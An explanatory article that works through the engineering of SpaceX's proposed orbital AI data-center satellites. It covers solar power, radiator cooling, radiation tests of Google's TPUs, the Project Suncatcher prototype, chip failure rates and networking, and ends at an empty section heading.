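Manufacturers rate a solar panel by its output under 1,000 watts of sunlight per square meter. On the ground, its average output is only a fraction of that rating because of night, low sun and weather. In constant sunlight above the atmosphere, it would average 1.361 times the rating if the cells were equally efficient there. Dividing 1.361 by the fraction on the ground gives the multiplier, which is the ratio of the panel's average output in orbit to its average output on the ground.

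Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare orbit with a panel "at mid-latitude". In a year of constant sunlight, a square meter in orbit receives about 11,900 kilowatt-hours. Their panel on the ground would receive an eighth of that, about 1,490, and so would average 17% of its rating. That average is reasonable for a fixed panel in a temperate place with ordinary weather, but a company building a large solar farm would look for somewhere sunnier. Patel assumes 25%, which gives a multiplier of 5.4, close to Musk's. Forethought, which compares orbit with good sites on the ground, puts the advantage at three to five times.

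| Panel on the ground | Average output as share of rating | Multiplier with new cells and constant sunlight | Multiplier with 95% sunlight, averaged over five years of aging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, better site | 32% | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Forethought, other site | 28% | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Patel's assumption | 25% | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Implied by Google's "up to eight times" | 17% | 8.0 | 6.2 |

The last column uses Forethought's aging rate for cells in orbit and ignores aging on the ground, which is much slower. So for a company that can choose its site, Musk's figure of five times is a little high over a satellite's life, and Google's figure of eight times is a best case.

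Orbit's advantage in battery capacity is far larger than either multiplier. A solar-powered gigawatt of compute needs 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to run through a night on the ground, but only about 0.35 gigawatt-hours to run through the longest eclipse in a dawn-dusk orbit.

### AI1 as SpaceX showed it in June

The first AI1 design was 20 meters high and 70 meters across, which is wider than a Boeing 747-8, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). Solar panels and a radiator set edge-on to the Sun take up most of it. SpaceX says the compute payload draws 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average. In the June video, Musk said it is almost impossible to keep a rack of GB300 chips at its maximum draw, and that 120 kilowatts is a more realistic average.

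At Musk's 250 watts per square meter, 150 kilowatts takes 600 square meters of panels. Spread along the full 70 meters, they would be 8.6 meters deep. Less generous assumptions call for more:

| Output per square meter | Panel area for 150 kW | Average depth along 70 m |
|---|---|---|
| 269 W, by the method of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | 557 m² | 8.0 m |
| 250 W, Musk's assumption | 600 m² | 8.6 m |
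| 196 W, as on Starlink V3 | 765 m² | 10.9 m |
| 165 W, Musk's assumption after five years of aging | 910 m² | 13.0 m |

A rectangle with the published dimensions has an area of 1,400 square meters, so even the largest of these arrays would fit. The real array must be somewhat bigger than calculated, because the pumps, laser links and thrusters also need power, but the published dimensions are still consistent with the promised power.

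AI1's solar wings would be much larger than those of Starlink satellites. *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives wingspans of about 11 meters for Starlink V1.5, 30 for V2 Mini and 60 for V3. V3 has 257 square meters of panels, so its wings average a little over four meters deep. AI1's wings would be only slightly longer than V3's but at least twice as deep.

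### The Nvidia version

By late August the design had grown. Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* (2026) gives a wingspan of 75 meters, peak power of 250 kilowatts and average power of 175 kilowatts. At that average, a gigawatt takes about 5,700 satellites instead of 8,300, and a million satellites would provide 175 gigawatts instead of 120.

The extra power probably reflects a newer generation of chips. On August 24, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the first Starmind satellite would carry an adapted version of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and Vera processors. The Vera processors do the ordinary computing that supports the AI model, such as running code and calling other software.

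Nvidia was already selling to the space industry. In March, it announced a Vera Rubin module for spacecraft with limited room and power, and named Planet, Google's partner in Project Suncatcher, among the companies using its hardware for space missions (NVIDIA, 2026).

The Nvidia deal seems to have narrowed SpaceX's choice of chips. In June, Musk said SpaceX would also design a version of AI1 for Google's TPUs, and the company describes itself as "AI chip vendor agnostic" on its web page, which lists the June specifications. In early August, Leong (2026) reported an exclusive commitment to Nvidia in *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers*.

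Musk called the new system "significantly simpler, lower cost, denser and lighter than a traditional rack", according to Channel Insider. NVIDIA was more guarded, describing the constraints in orbit as "dramatically different" and saying the two companies were working to adapt the rack to them.

Accounts of the solar array differ somewhat. At 250 watts per square meter, generating the peak of 250 kilowatts would take 1,000 square meters of panels, while generating the average of 175 kilowatts would take only 700. Jin cites earlier specifications in which batteries help supply the 250-kilowatt peak and the average is 160–210 kilowatts, which would allow a smaller array. But Jin also reports that Musk said in a post around the start of October that the panels themselves would generate more than 250 kilowatts. Aging might explain the gap between peak and average, since an array that starts at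 250 kilowatts and loses 8% a year would deliver about 165 kilowatts after five years.

In the same post, Musk said the array would produce about 20% more than the International Space Station, which implies about 210 kilowatts for the station. The usual figure is roughly 100 kilowatts. Musk was probably comparing output in full sunlight, whereas the lower figure is what the station can use around the clock. The station can spend more than a third of an orbit in the Earth's shadow, so much of what its panels produce in sunlight goes into batteries. AI1's average of 175 kilowatts would be about 1.75 times the station's continuous supply.

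### How big a step is it?

Musk argued in June that AI1 is easier to design than a Starlink satellite because it doesn't need large, complicated antennas. Dahl said its main parts evolved from hardware that SpaceX had already launched, though he spoke of V3's solar technology as something the company was still "going to use".

Ars Technica noted in July that the size and power of the individual satellites had been largely unknown until that video. It estimated that the full constellation would have tens of millions of advanced GPUs, possibly up to 100 million. A million racks of 72 GPUs would hold 72 million, all of which would need solar power.

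Rebekah Reed, a former NASA official now at Harvard's Belfer Center, told Michigan Public that the solar arrays and radiators together require either very large satellites or very large constellations. SpaceX plans both. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* warns that the consequences of debris strikes and of flexing grow with a satellite's area and span. Weight is also tight. At Starlink V3's output per kilogram, the 150-kilowatt array alone would weigh about 1.6 tonnes, while SpaceX's target for the whole satellite works out to little more than two tonnes.

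Forethought is optimistic about orbital computing overall but thinks that people who describe it as Starlink with more chips underestimate the work. A communications satellite doesn't have to power a dense block of GPUs, and nobody has packed computing hardware that tightly in space.

Some engineers would avoid the problem by spreading the chips out. Bargatin and colleagues propose a chain of thousands of small units on a tether several kilometers long, each with its own panels and about two kilowatts of power. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* describes a design with the chips mounted on the solar panels, which also act as radiators. Both designs are for inference, and they shorten the distance power travels but lengthen the distance data travels between chips. SpaceX would instead bring the output of two wings, each about 35 meters long,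 to a single rack where 72 GPUs can work closely together.

Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory distrusts rough calculations of this kind. In a paper described in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026), he argues that companies are basing whole business plans on them and that the technology to exploit orbit's advantages is a long way off. For the solar panels, a rough calculation is a fair guide, because Starlink satellites already generate tens of kilowatts with ordinary silicon cells. AI1 needs three to five times as much power as Starlink V3, which is a demanding increase but requires no new physics. The harder problem is cooling the chips, which turn nearly all of that power into heat.

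## Getting rid of heat in a vacuum

A chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, so nearly all the electricity that enters it turns into heat. Each time a transistor switches, current flows through resistive material and warms the chip. Some current also leaks through transistors that are switched off. A satellite's laser beams carry away very little power compared with AI1's average of 120 kilowatts.

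Brookings' *Orbital data centers feasibility gap is a governance risk* describes how data centers on the ground pass this heat from the chips to a liquid and then to the surrounding air. In orbit there is no air to absorb it, and although space is cold, the vacuum insulates the satellite much as a vacuum flask insulates hot coffee. A satellite could boil water and vent the steam, but removing 120 kilowatts this way would use more than four tonnes of water a day, about twice the planned weight of the whole satellite. A machine that has to run for years can only shed its heat by radiation, the infrared light that every warm object gives off and that can cross a vacuum.

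### How large a radiator AI1 needs

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

P = ε σ A T⁴

P is the radiated power in watts, A is the surface's area in square meters, and T is its absolute temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity ε, which runs from 0 to 1, is the ratio of the power the surface radiates to the power a perfect emitter would radiate at the same temperature. The Stefan-Boltzmann constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.

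At 60°C (333 kelvins) and an emissivity of 0.9, each square meter of surface radiates about 629 watts, so getting rid of 120 kilowatts takes about 190 square meters. A flat panel that radiates from both sides needs half that area, about 95 square meters.

A radiator also absorbs heat. SpaceX would turn AI1's radiator edge-on to the Sun to keep most direct sunlight off it. But the Earth emits infrared, and a surface that emits infrared well absorbs it equally well. Forethought originally calculated that a two-sided panel at 20°C would lose a net 633 watts per square meter. A reader objected that it would emit 770 watts and absorb 248, for a net loss of 522. Forethought's author accepted part of the correction but expected the final figure to be above 633, which would put the absorbed heat below about 140 watts. The last column of this table uses the reader's more pessimistic number.

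| Radiator temperature | Emitted per m² of surface | Surface for 120 kW | Two-sided panel for 120 kW | Same panel, absorbing 248 W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 377 W | 318 m² | 159 m² | 237 m² |
| 45°C | 523 W | 230 m² | 115 m² | 150 m² |
| 60°C | 629 W | 191 m² | 95 m² | 119 m² |
| 80°C | 794 W | 151 m² | 76 m² | 90 m² |

Temperature matters so much because the heat a panel emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Warming a panel from 20°C to 80°C increases its absolute temperature by only a fifth but more than doubles the heat it emits.

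The June design of AI1 has 110 square meters of radiator, according to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*. In the June video, transcribed as *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* (2026), SpaceX assumed that each square meter of two-sided panel would get rid of 1,400 watts. At that rate, the radiator would get rid of 154 kilowatts, just above the satellite's peak of 150.

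The radiator's area is plausible, but the radiator has to run hot. At an emissivity of 0.9, a panel must average 69°C to emit 1,400 watts per square meter from both sides combined, or 83°C if it also absorbs the reader's 248 watts per square meter. At the average load of 120 kilowatts, the same panel would settle between 48°C and 65°C.

When SpaceX raised the satellite's power over the summer, it also enlarged the radiator to 1,700 square feet (about 158 square meters), according to Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (2026). The radiator grew by 44% and the average power by 46%, so the average load per square meter hardly changed. The load at peak power rose to almost 1,600 watts per square meter, which would require the radiator to run at about 80°C even if it absorbed no outside heat. SpaceX seems to have sized the radiator for average power. In July, Musk said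 that GPUs running inference around the clock average about two-thirds of their peak power, as Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026) reports. The coolant and metal can absorb short peaks because they take time to warm up.

### From the chip to the panel

In a liquid-cooled rack, each GPU sits against a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside. A pump pushes liquid through the channels, where it picks up heat, and then through tubes in the radiator. The heat spreads from the tubes into the radiator panel, which emits it as infrared, and the cooled liquid returns to the chips.

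Chips must be hotter than their coolant to shed heat into it. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* estimates that Nvidia's Rubin GPUs run at 85–90°C inside when the coolant is at 45°C. With coolant at 60°C, they would reach about 104°C, just below Nvidia's limit of 105°C. If the coolant were any hotter, the chips would have to slow down. If the coolant and the radiator are the same temperature, as the paper assumes, AI1's radiator at 48–65°C would keep the chips somewhere between comfortably below the limit and slightly above it at average load. A long spell at peak power would push them over it.

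Hot chips also waste energy. By the paper's estimate, going from 45°C to 60°C coolant slows the chips by 14% and raises the energy for each token (the fragment of text a model produces at each step) by 29%. The hotter radiator can be 17% smaller for the same amount of heat, but the chips produce more heat per token, so it has to be about 7% larger for the same output. These figures are extrapolated from a single published operating point, so the 7% is uncertain. They suggest that SpaceX can't shrink the radiator just by letting everything run hotter. It would need better cold plates, which narrow the temperature gap between chip and coolant.

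The cooling loop can fail if a pump wears out, a joint leaks, or a micrometeoroid (a fast grain of natural dust) pierces a tube and lets the coolant escape. The radiator also has to unfold after launch. If it jams, the satellite may be unable to use its power because it can't shed the heat. SpaceX plans redundant pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids and debris.

Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, still expects AI1 to fail more often than Starlink satellites. In a news article that the blogger paserbyp reposted, he says most satellites avoid pumped cooling because of its weight and power consumption, and that a redundant loop adds more weight. The June video did not name the coolant. Lewis thinks water is unlikely because of its freezing and boiling points, and expects ammonia, which the International Space Station uses outside its cabin.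 Ammonia stays liquid in deep cold, but at 60°C it needs about 26 times atmospheric pressure to stay liquid, so every tube and joint in a radiator that hot would have to hold that pressure for years.

Past cooling failures on crewed spacecraft support Lewis. One of the station's two ammonia pumps failed in 2010, and astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace it. In December 2022 a Soyuz capsule docked at the station lost its coolant through a hole less than a millimeter wide, which the Russian space agency blamed on a micrometeoroid. Nobody will visit a Starmind satellite to replace a pump. SpaceX can accept some failures in a fleet of thousands, but each satellite carries one rack, so a failed cooling system disables all 72 of its GPUs.

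### Is cooling easier in space?

Musk said in the June video that cooling is "much easier in space than it is on Earth" because a satellite can radiate its heat into the vacuum. Benzinga's *SPCX CEO Elon Musk Mocks AI-in-Space Critics* (2026) reports that on August 31 he mocked self-described experts for calling orbital AI impossible without knowing how much heat a radiator rejects per square meter, how warm the coolant is or how hot a GPU can run.

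Cooling a data center in orbit is physically possible. A radiator of 110 square meters is less than a fifth the size of the solar array that AI1 needs anyway.

Musk is also right that a satellite needs much less cooling machinery. It uses no water and isn't affected by weather. SpaceX says that eliminating chillers, cooling towers and fans cuts the power used for cooling by an order of magnitude. Musk allowed 40% for cooling in the hottest hour of the year in Memphis. A tenth of that would be 4%, or about five kilowatts on AI1, which is plausible for pumps.

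The comparison makes orbit look better than it is, though, because the same chips have become easier to cool on the ground. Coolant at 45°C is warmer than the outside air almost everywhere on Earth, so a data center can cool it with large outdoor radiators and fans, and rarely needs chillers or evaporating water.

On Earth, air carries the heat away for free, and its weight doesn't matter. In orbit, a radiator has to do this instead, and SpaceX has to launch every kilogram of it, a disadvantage that Benjamin Lee, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, raised in Scientific American. Existing radiators are far too heavy. Those on the Space Station shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, according to Forethought, so a similar radiator for 120 kilowatts would weigh about nine tonnes. They shed so little partly because the station's ammonia has to be cold enough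 to cool a cabin with people in it, and a colder panel radiates less.

Forethought thinks new radiators made of thin, specially coated carbon-fiber panels could shed 170–360 watts of heat per kilogram. It therefore thinks cooling is easier than people commonly assume, and estimates that it would account for only 2–5% of an orbital data center's cost. Prototype panels have shown the necessary material properties, but nobody has deployed such a radiator at this scale.

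Even at those weights, AI1 has little mass to spare. A radiator for the June design's 150-kilowatt peak would weigh roughly 420–880 kilograms. Solar wings like those of Starlink V3 would add about 1.6 tonnes, for a total of 2.0–2.5 tonnes. SpaceX's target for the entire satellite, including the chips, is about 2.1 tonnes.

Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, is more pessimistic. He allows 2,500 square meters of radiator per megawatt, so AI1 would need 300 square meters for its average load. In his base case, the solar panels, batteries and radiator together weigh 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt, while SpaceX's target of 70 kilowatts per ton allows about 14 kilograms per kilowatt for everything on board. His estimates may be too cautious for a company that builds thousands of identical satellites, but SpaceX has not yet flown a satellite that beats them.

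Musk's claim that cooling is "much easier" in orbit holds for running the cooling system but not for building it. A ground operator who misjudges the cooling can add another fan, but SpaceX has to get the size, weight and reliability right before launch, with a radiator several times lighter per kilowatt than appears realistic from Turyshev's figures.

### Chips on the back of the solar panels

A designer can also avoid the pumps and the separate radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, an April 2026 paper by Stephen Gaalema, Samuel Indyk and Clinton Staley of the University of Austin, describes a design that spreads the chips over the backs of the solar panels. The front of each panel always faces the Sun, so the shaded back can radiate heat into space.

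Each panel is 1.7 meters square, less than seven millimeters thick, and supplies one kilowatt to a small module of chips. A four-millimeter vacuum gap behind the solar cells keeps most of their heat away from the chips. The next layer is a vapor chamber, a flat sealed container with a little water in it. The water evaporates where the chips heat it, and the vapor spreads out and condenses on the cooler parts of the chamber. A mesh then wicks the liquid back to the chips. This cycle carries heat up to about a meter with no moving parts.

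The radiating surface is so large that it can stay cool. Each square meter of the back must shed about 460 watts: 367 from the chips, 80 that leak through from the solar cells and 12 from the Earth. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 emits that much at 35°C. The chips would run at about 41°C, less than half the Celsius temperature of a Rubin GPU in a liquid-cooled rack. The paper estimates that they could run 27% faster than chips cooled with 60°C coolant and use about a quarter less energy per token.

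The full satellite would have about 16,600 panels in a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long. It would supply 16 megawatts, weigh about 150 tons and roll up around a central cylinder to fit into one Starship. That is 112 kilowatts per ton, compared with the 70 that SpaceX lists for AI1. The radiator, which also supports the solar cells, makes up three-quarters of the panels' weight.

But most of that advantage comes from the solar cells. The design assumes cells that combine silicon with a thin layer of perovskite, a newer material, and produce 363 watts per square meter. If the cells produced only the 250 watts that Musk assumes for AI1, the same structure would deliver about 77 kilowatts per ton, hardly better than SpaceX's target. Nearly every other component would also have to be custom-made, and the paper calls its own thermal analysis "rough".

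Debris would routinely puncture the vapor chambers, because their outer walls are only a quarter of a millimeter of aluminum and the satellite would expose about 45,000 square meters of them. Each puncture would disable only one kilowatt of chips. The other panels would keep working, and the software would route jobs around the disabled chips. However, this layout would slow communication, because the chips would sit more than a meter apart and exchange data mainly with their immediate neighbors.

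## AI chips under radiation, and Google's test satellite

Chips in orbit have to withstand radiation as well as stay cool. The atmosphere stops most fast particles before they reach a data center on the ground, but a satellite flies above that protection. The particles most likely to get through its walls are protons, many of them trapped by Earth's magnetic field, and galactic cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei from outside the solar system traveling at close to the speed of light.

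### Slow damage and sudden errors

Slow damage depends on the dose, the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of material. Engineers measure dose in rads (one rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram). Particles that pass through a chip's thin insulating layers leave behind electric charge, which builds up over months and years. Transistors then switch at the wrong voltage and leak current, until parts of the chip stop working.

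A single particle can also cause an error instantly. It frees a dense trail of charge as it crosses the silicon, and if the trail runs through a memory cell, it can turn a stored 0 into a 1, an error called a bit flip. A hit in the chip's control circuits can freeze the chip until it is restarted. The most awkward result is silent data corruption, in which the chip keeps running and returns a wrong number without reporting a fault.

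Memory is a weak point because it holds so many bits, each as a tiny electrical state. AI chips protect it with error-correcting codes, which store a few check bits with each block of data. If one bit in the block flips, the check bits show which one, and the hardware flips it back. If several flip, the hardware can usually detect only that the block is wrong, and the job has to stop and reload. These codes protect data only while it is in memory, so they don't catch errors in the chip's arithmetic.

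Shielding lowers the dose but adds weight. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume protection equal to 10 millimeters of aluminum, which would leave the chips with about 150 rads a year in Google's chosen orbit. That much aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so wrapping a box the size of a standard server rack would take about 230 kilograms, more than a tenth of SpaceX's target weight for the whole AI1 satellite. The added weight could be lower, because the satellite's structure and cold plates would provide some of the shielding and SpaceX may pack its rack into a smaller box. Making the walls thicker helps less and less, because the particles that still get through are the most penetrating.

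### Trillium in a proton beam

Spacecraft builders have traditionally used radiation-hardened processors, which are far slower than current chips. Some missions, including NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, have flown ordinary processors, but AI chips are much larger and have smaller transistors. Google therefore took Trillium, the sixth generation of its TPU, and its host server to a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis. The cyclotron fired protons at 67 million electronvolts (MeV), enough energy to cross 18 millimeters of aluminum. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe the results as the first published for a chip of this kind.

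The chips ran at full power during the test. Their main heatsinks would have blocked the proton beam, so Google fired it from below, through the chassis, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board. The protons lost some energy on the way, but Google used film that darkens under radiation to confirm that most of them reached the chip. Google varied the intensity from about 2 rads a minute to 1,000. At the highest setting, a chip received in 45 seconds the 750 rads that Google expects over five years in orbit.

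Meanwhile, the chips ran three kinds of software. One wrote patterns to the high-bandwidth memory and read them back, another did mostly arithmetic, and the third ran a transformer, the type of AI model behind chatbots.

The high-bandwidth memory was the first part to show slow damage, behaving irregularly after 2,000 rads, nearly three times the expected five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose any chip received and the equivalent of a century's exposure in that orbit. No chip failed completely because of its dose. In *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Travis Beals, who leads the project, calls Trillium "surprisingly radiation-hard".

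Most of the sudden errors came from the processor's logic and its SRAM, the small, fast memory on the processor itself, rather than from the high-bandwidth memory. The paper gives the average radiation dose per error, which I converted into an error rate in orbit using a dose of 150 rads a year. The last column is based on 72 chips like Trillium, the same as the number of GPUs in one AI1 satellite.

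| Type of error | Average dose per error | Errors per chip per year | In a group of 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 17 rads | 9 | one every 14 hours |
| Memory error beyond correction | 44 rads | 3.4 | one every 36 hours |
| Crash of the chip | 5,000 rads | 0.03 | two a year |

The host server would also crash about once every 17 months, from hits to its processor or its memory.

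At these rates, radiation would silently corrupt about one answer in three million if a chip handles one inference request per second. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this likely to be acceptable, and language models make ordinary mistakes far more often.

Training is harder because the chips combine their results at every step, so a wrong number from one chip can spread to the whole model. With 10,000 chips, a silent error would occur about every six minutes, and an uncorrectable memory error every 15 minutes. An operator can recover from the memory error by restarting from a saved copy. The silent error may do no harm, or it may spoil hours of work before anyone notices. Data centers on the ground also have silent errors, from causes other than radiation, and their operators have ways to look for them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how well those methods would work in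 orbit. That question matters for Musk's prediction of almost 100%, which covers training as well as inference.

The results don't apply directly to Starmind. SpaceX plans to fly Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which have smaller transistors. Chips became less sensitive to radiation over successive generations, but according to the paper, this trend stopped at about the 5-nanometer generation. A proton beam also can't fully imitate cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei such as iron that leave much denser trails of charge. The figure of 150 rads a year is for a fairly low orbit, but SpaceX's application to the FCC covers orbits up to 2,000 kilometers, where the belt of trapped protons is much more intense.

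### Google's satellite in orbit

In November 2025, Google planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, but it has since put a simpler mission first. On October 1, 2026, a SpaceX Falcon 9 launched one Google satellite from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*. The flight, Transporter-18, was a rideshare. It carried more than 100 other spacecraft, according to Сизов (2026) in *Перший супутник для центру обробки даних Google працює онлайн і пише вірші*.

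Planet, which normally builds satellites that photograph the Earth, developed the spacecraft with Google. It carries four TPUs and is meant to show how they handle launch, radiation and extreme temperatures. During the roughly ten-minute ride to orbit, the force on a spacecraft is up to ten times that of gravity, and the force on individual components can be 50 to 100 times that of gravity. Google prepared by shaking the satellite along all three axes and testing it in a vacuum chamber that simulates the temperatures of space.

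The satellite needed about three weeks of checks before it could do any computing. In the last week of October, as it passed over a ground station, Google sent it a prompt asking for a haiku from the point of view of a TPU in orbit. Gemma 4, an AI model loaded before launch, wrote one that ended "Starlight feeds my core", and the satellite sent the text down as it flew over Svalbard in the Norwegian Arctic. Beals (2026) announced the reply on October 30 in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. The team then asked for limericks and reports on the satellite's systems, according to *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026).

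The satellite can run only one of its four TPUs at a time, and only in short bursts. Stanciuc puts the limit at about 20 minutes and attributes it to the power supply, which produces at most one kilowatt. John Ruwitch, reporting for the American radio network NPR on launch day, gave 15 minutes and attributed it to heat. Both explanations could be true. A Google DeepMind employee wrote that the model ran on stored solar energy, which suggests the TPU drains a battery faster than the panels refill it. Beals said the radiators are among the heaviest parts of the spacecraft, so the designers had a reason to keep them small.

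The haiku shows that a TPU, its server, its cooling and its radio link all survived the launch and can work together in orbit. It reveals almost nothing about radiation, because nobody could have known if a stray proton had changed a word. To count silent errors, Google has to run calculations whose answers it already knows and look for differences, as it did in the beam. At the start of November, Google had not yet run the orbital tests of the TPUs under heat and radiation.

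### Starcloud's earlier flight

Google calls the haiku the first AI response from a data-center-class *TPU* in orbit. It has to specify the TPU because in November 2025 Starcloud, a venture-backed startup, launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100, a GPU that AI companies have bought in huge numbers for data centers on the ground. Ruwitch reports that Starcloud used the chip to demonstrate a version of Google's Gemini AI from space.

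Starcloud has as much at stake in orbital computing as SpaceX does. Its founder, Philip Johnston, argues in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Greetings, Earthlings* that space will become the main location for AI computing within a decade. The demonstration is still useful evidence, because Starcloud and Google used chips from different designers and both got an AI model working in orbit. An H100 is also more similar to the GPUs that SpaceX wants to fly than a TPU is. But flying a single GPU doesn't test the fast connections between 72 of them, or the pumps and radiator that must remove more than 100 kilowatts of heat.

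### What four chips can show

A small test is good at finding faults that affect every copy of a design. If launch vibration cracks a joint under the chip, or the server can't restart itself after a particle hit, one satellite with four TPUs is enough to reveal it. Google would then know about the fault before launching thousands of TPUs.

The test is less informative about slow damage. Google hopes to operate the satellite for a year. If its dose estimate is right, each chip will absorb about 150 rads in that time, a fifth of the five-year total and less than a tenth of the dose at which Trillium's memory first showed irregularities. All four chips should easily survive that. A failure would be alarming, but a year without one would add little to what the beam test already showed.

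The short bursts also make silent errors hard to count. A Trillium chip that ran all year should have about nine. If one TPU runs for 20 minutes on every orbit, it should have only about two a year, and if it runs for 20 minutes once a day, it should have one every eight years. With one run a day, a full year without silent errors would still be compatible with more than 20 times the rate predicted from the beam test. Corrected memory errors are presumably more common and could provide a better count, but Trillium's memory reports them only once they exceed a threshold that the manufacturer sets.

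The largest gap between this test and Starmind is in scale, because a test of four chips is unlikely to reveal rare faults. Suppose a fault destroys one chip in a thousand each year. The test would have a 0.4% chance of revealing it during the mission, but a million satellites with 72 GPUs each would lose 72,000 chips a year to it, or about 200 a day. A small fleet also can't show how a large one would cope when many satellites have trouble at the same time, for example during a solar storm, when the Sun emits bursts of fast protons. Satellites in near-polar orbits are exposed to these protons because the Earth's magnetic field gives the least protection near the poles.

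Google plans to learn this in stages. If the TPUs do well, it will launch two satellites in 2027 that generate more power and exchange data by laser. A larger launch on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket should follow in early 2029, with each satellite carrying about as much compute as one data center rack, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026). SpaceX wants to fly a full rack on its first Starmind satellite, possibly by the end of 2027. It has far more experience than Google at operating satellites and can absorb the loss of a few. But it would be testing the chips, cooling and power supply all at once, so the cause of a failure could be harder to identify.

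### Chips that nobody can replace

On the ground, a technician can quickly and cheaply replace a TPU that fails. Brandon Lucia, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ruwitch that the cost and complexity of this kind of maintenance grow in orbit by "a factor of 10, maybe a factor of 100".

Chips fail often enough on the ground for this to matter. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected faults had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs, about once every three hours. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused roughly half of the interruptions. If each of those had permanently disabled a GPU, the failure rate would be about 9% a year, the rate Forethought assumes for orbit. But many such faults clear after a restart, so the permanent failure rate is probably lower.

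Musk replies that SpaceX can find early faults before launch. Electronics tend to fail either soon after first use, because of manufacturing defects, or much later, when they wear out. SpaceX could run each rack on the ground for a few weeks, replace whatever breaks, and then launch it. This should help a good deal, but it can't prevent random failures during a chip's working life or failures from radiation. Launch can also damage a rack that passed every test, though SpaceX could reduce that risk by shaking the rack beforehand and testing it again.

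The cost of these failures depends mainly on the failure rate that remains after testing. In this table, 9% is Forethought's assumption, while 5% and 2% represent moderate and very good results from ground testing.

| Chips lost per year | GPUs still working after five years, out of 72 | Average capacity over five years | GPUs needed at launch to end with 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 45 | 80% | 115 |
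| 5% | 56 | 88% | 93 |
| 2% | 65 | 95% | 80 |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call spare capacity the simplest solution. Spare chips need little extra cooling or power, since they stay off until another chip fails. But they are expensive, and a spare first switched on after three years is already three years out of date. AI1 may also have little power left for them, because by Forethought's figures its solar cells degrade about as fast as its chips fail.

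It may therefore be cheaper to launch few spares or none and let each satellite's capacity decline. In McKinsey's interview *The case for data centers in space*, Johnston puts the useful life of an orbital data center at about five years. An operator that plans to discard its satellites on that schedule loses little when a chip fails in the last year. Even at a failure rate of 9% a year, the average loss over the five years is a fifth of the capacity, which makes orbital computing more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Musk's confidence on this point seems mostly justified, at least for inference.

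The software also has to work around failures without help from a technician. It must detect that a chip has stopped, move the job elsewhere and restart the chip remotely if possible. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey of the field, lists fault recovery among the things such software must account for, along with changing connections, power and temperature. It concludes that many challenges remain before AI services in orbit can be reliable at scale.

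Spare chips don't help if a failure in the cooling loop, the main power converter or the computer that steers the satellite takes down the whole rack. If 1% of satellites failed this way each year, a complete Starmind constellation would lose 10,000 of them a year, about as many as Starlink has in orbit today.

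## Connecting the satellites to each other and to the ground

Some AI jobs fit on the single rack that each of SpaceX's first satellites would carry. Others need thousands of racks that constantly exchange data, which makes the network as important as the chips for those jobs.

Training a large model is the most demanding case. A model consists of numbers called parameters, a trillion or more in the largest models, which training adjusts in small steps over several months. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026), the usual method gives each rack a full copy of the model and a different slice of the training text. Each rack calculates how the parameters should change to fit its slice. The racks then average their results, an operation called all-reduce, before any starts the next step, so that the copies don't diverge. Van Berkel cites calculations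 by the research institute imec in which communication took 20–50% of the training time for GPT-3, a 2020 model, even on the ground.

Inference needs much less communication. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter. The 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack have about 20 terabytes of fast memory, so the rack can hold the whole model and serve many users on its own.

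In data centers on the ground, Google's TPUs exchange hundreds of gigabits per second per chip, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. In van Berkel's model of a ground data center, each rack has 72 outgoing links of 800 gigabits per second, or about 58 terabits per second in total (a terabit is 1,000 gigabits). Musk said in the June video, transcribed in The Singju Post, that AI1's lasers would carry about one terabit.

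### From the user to Starmind and back

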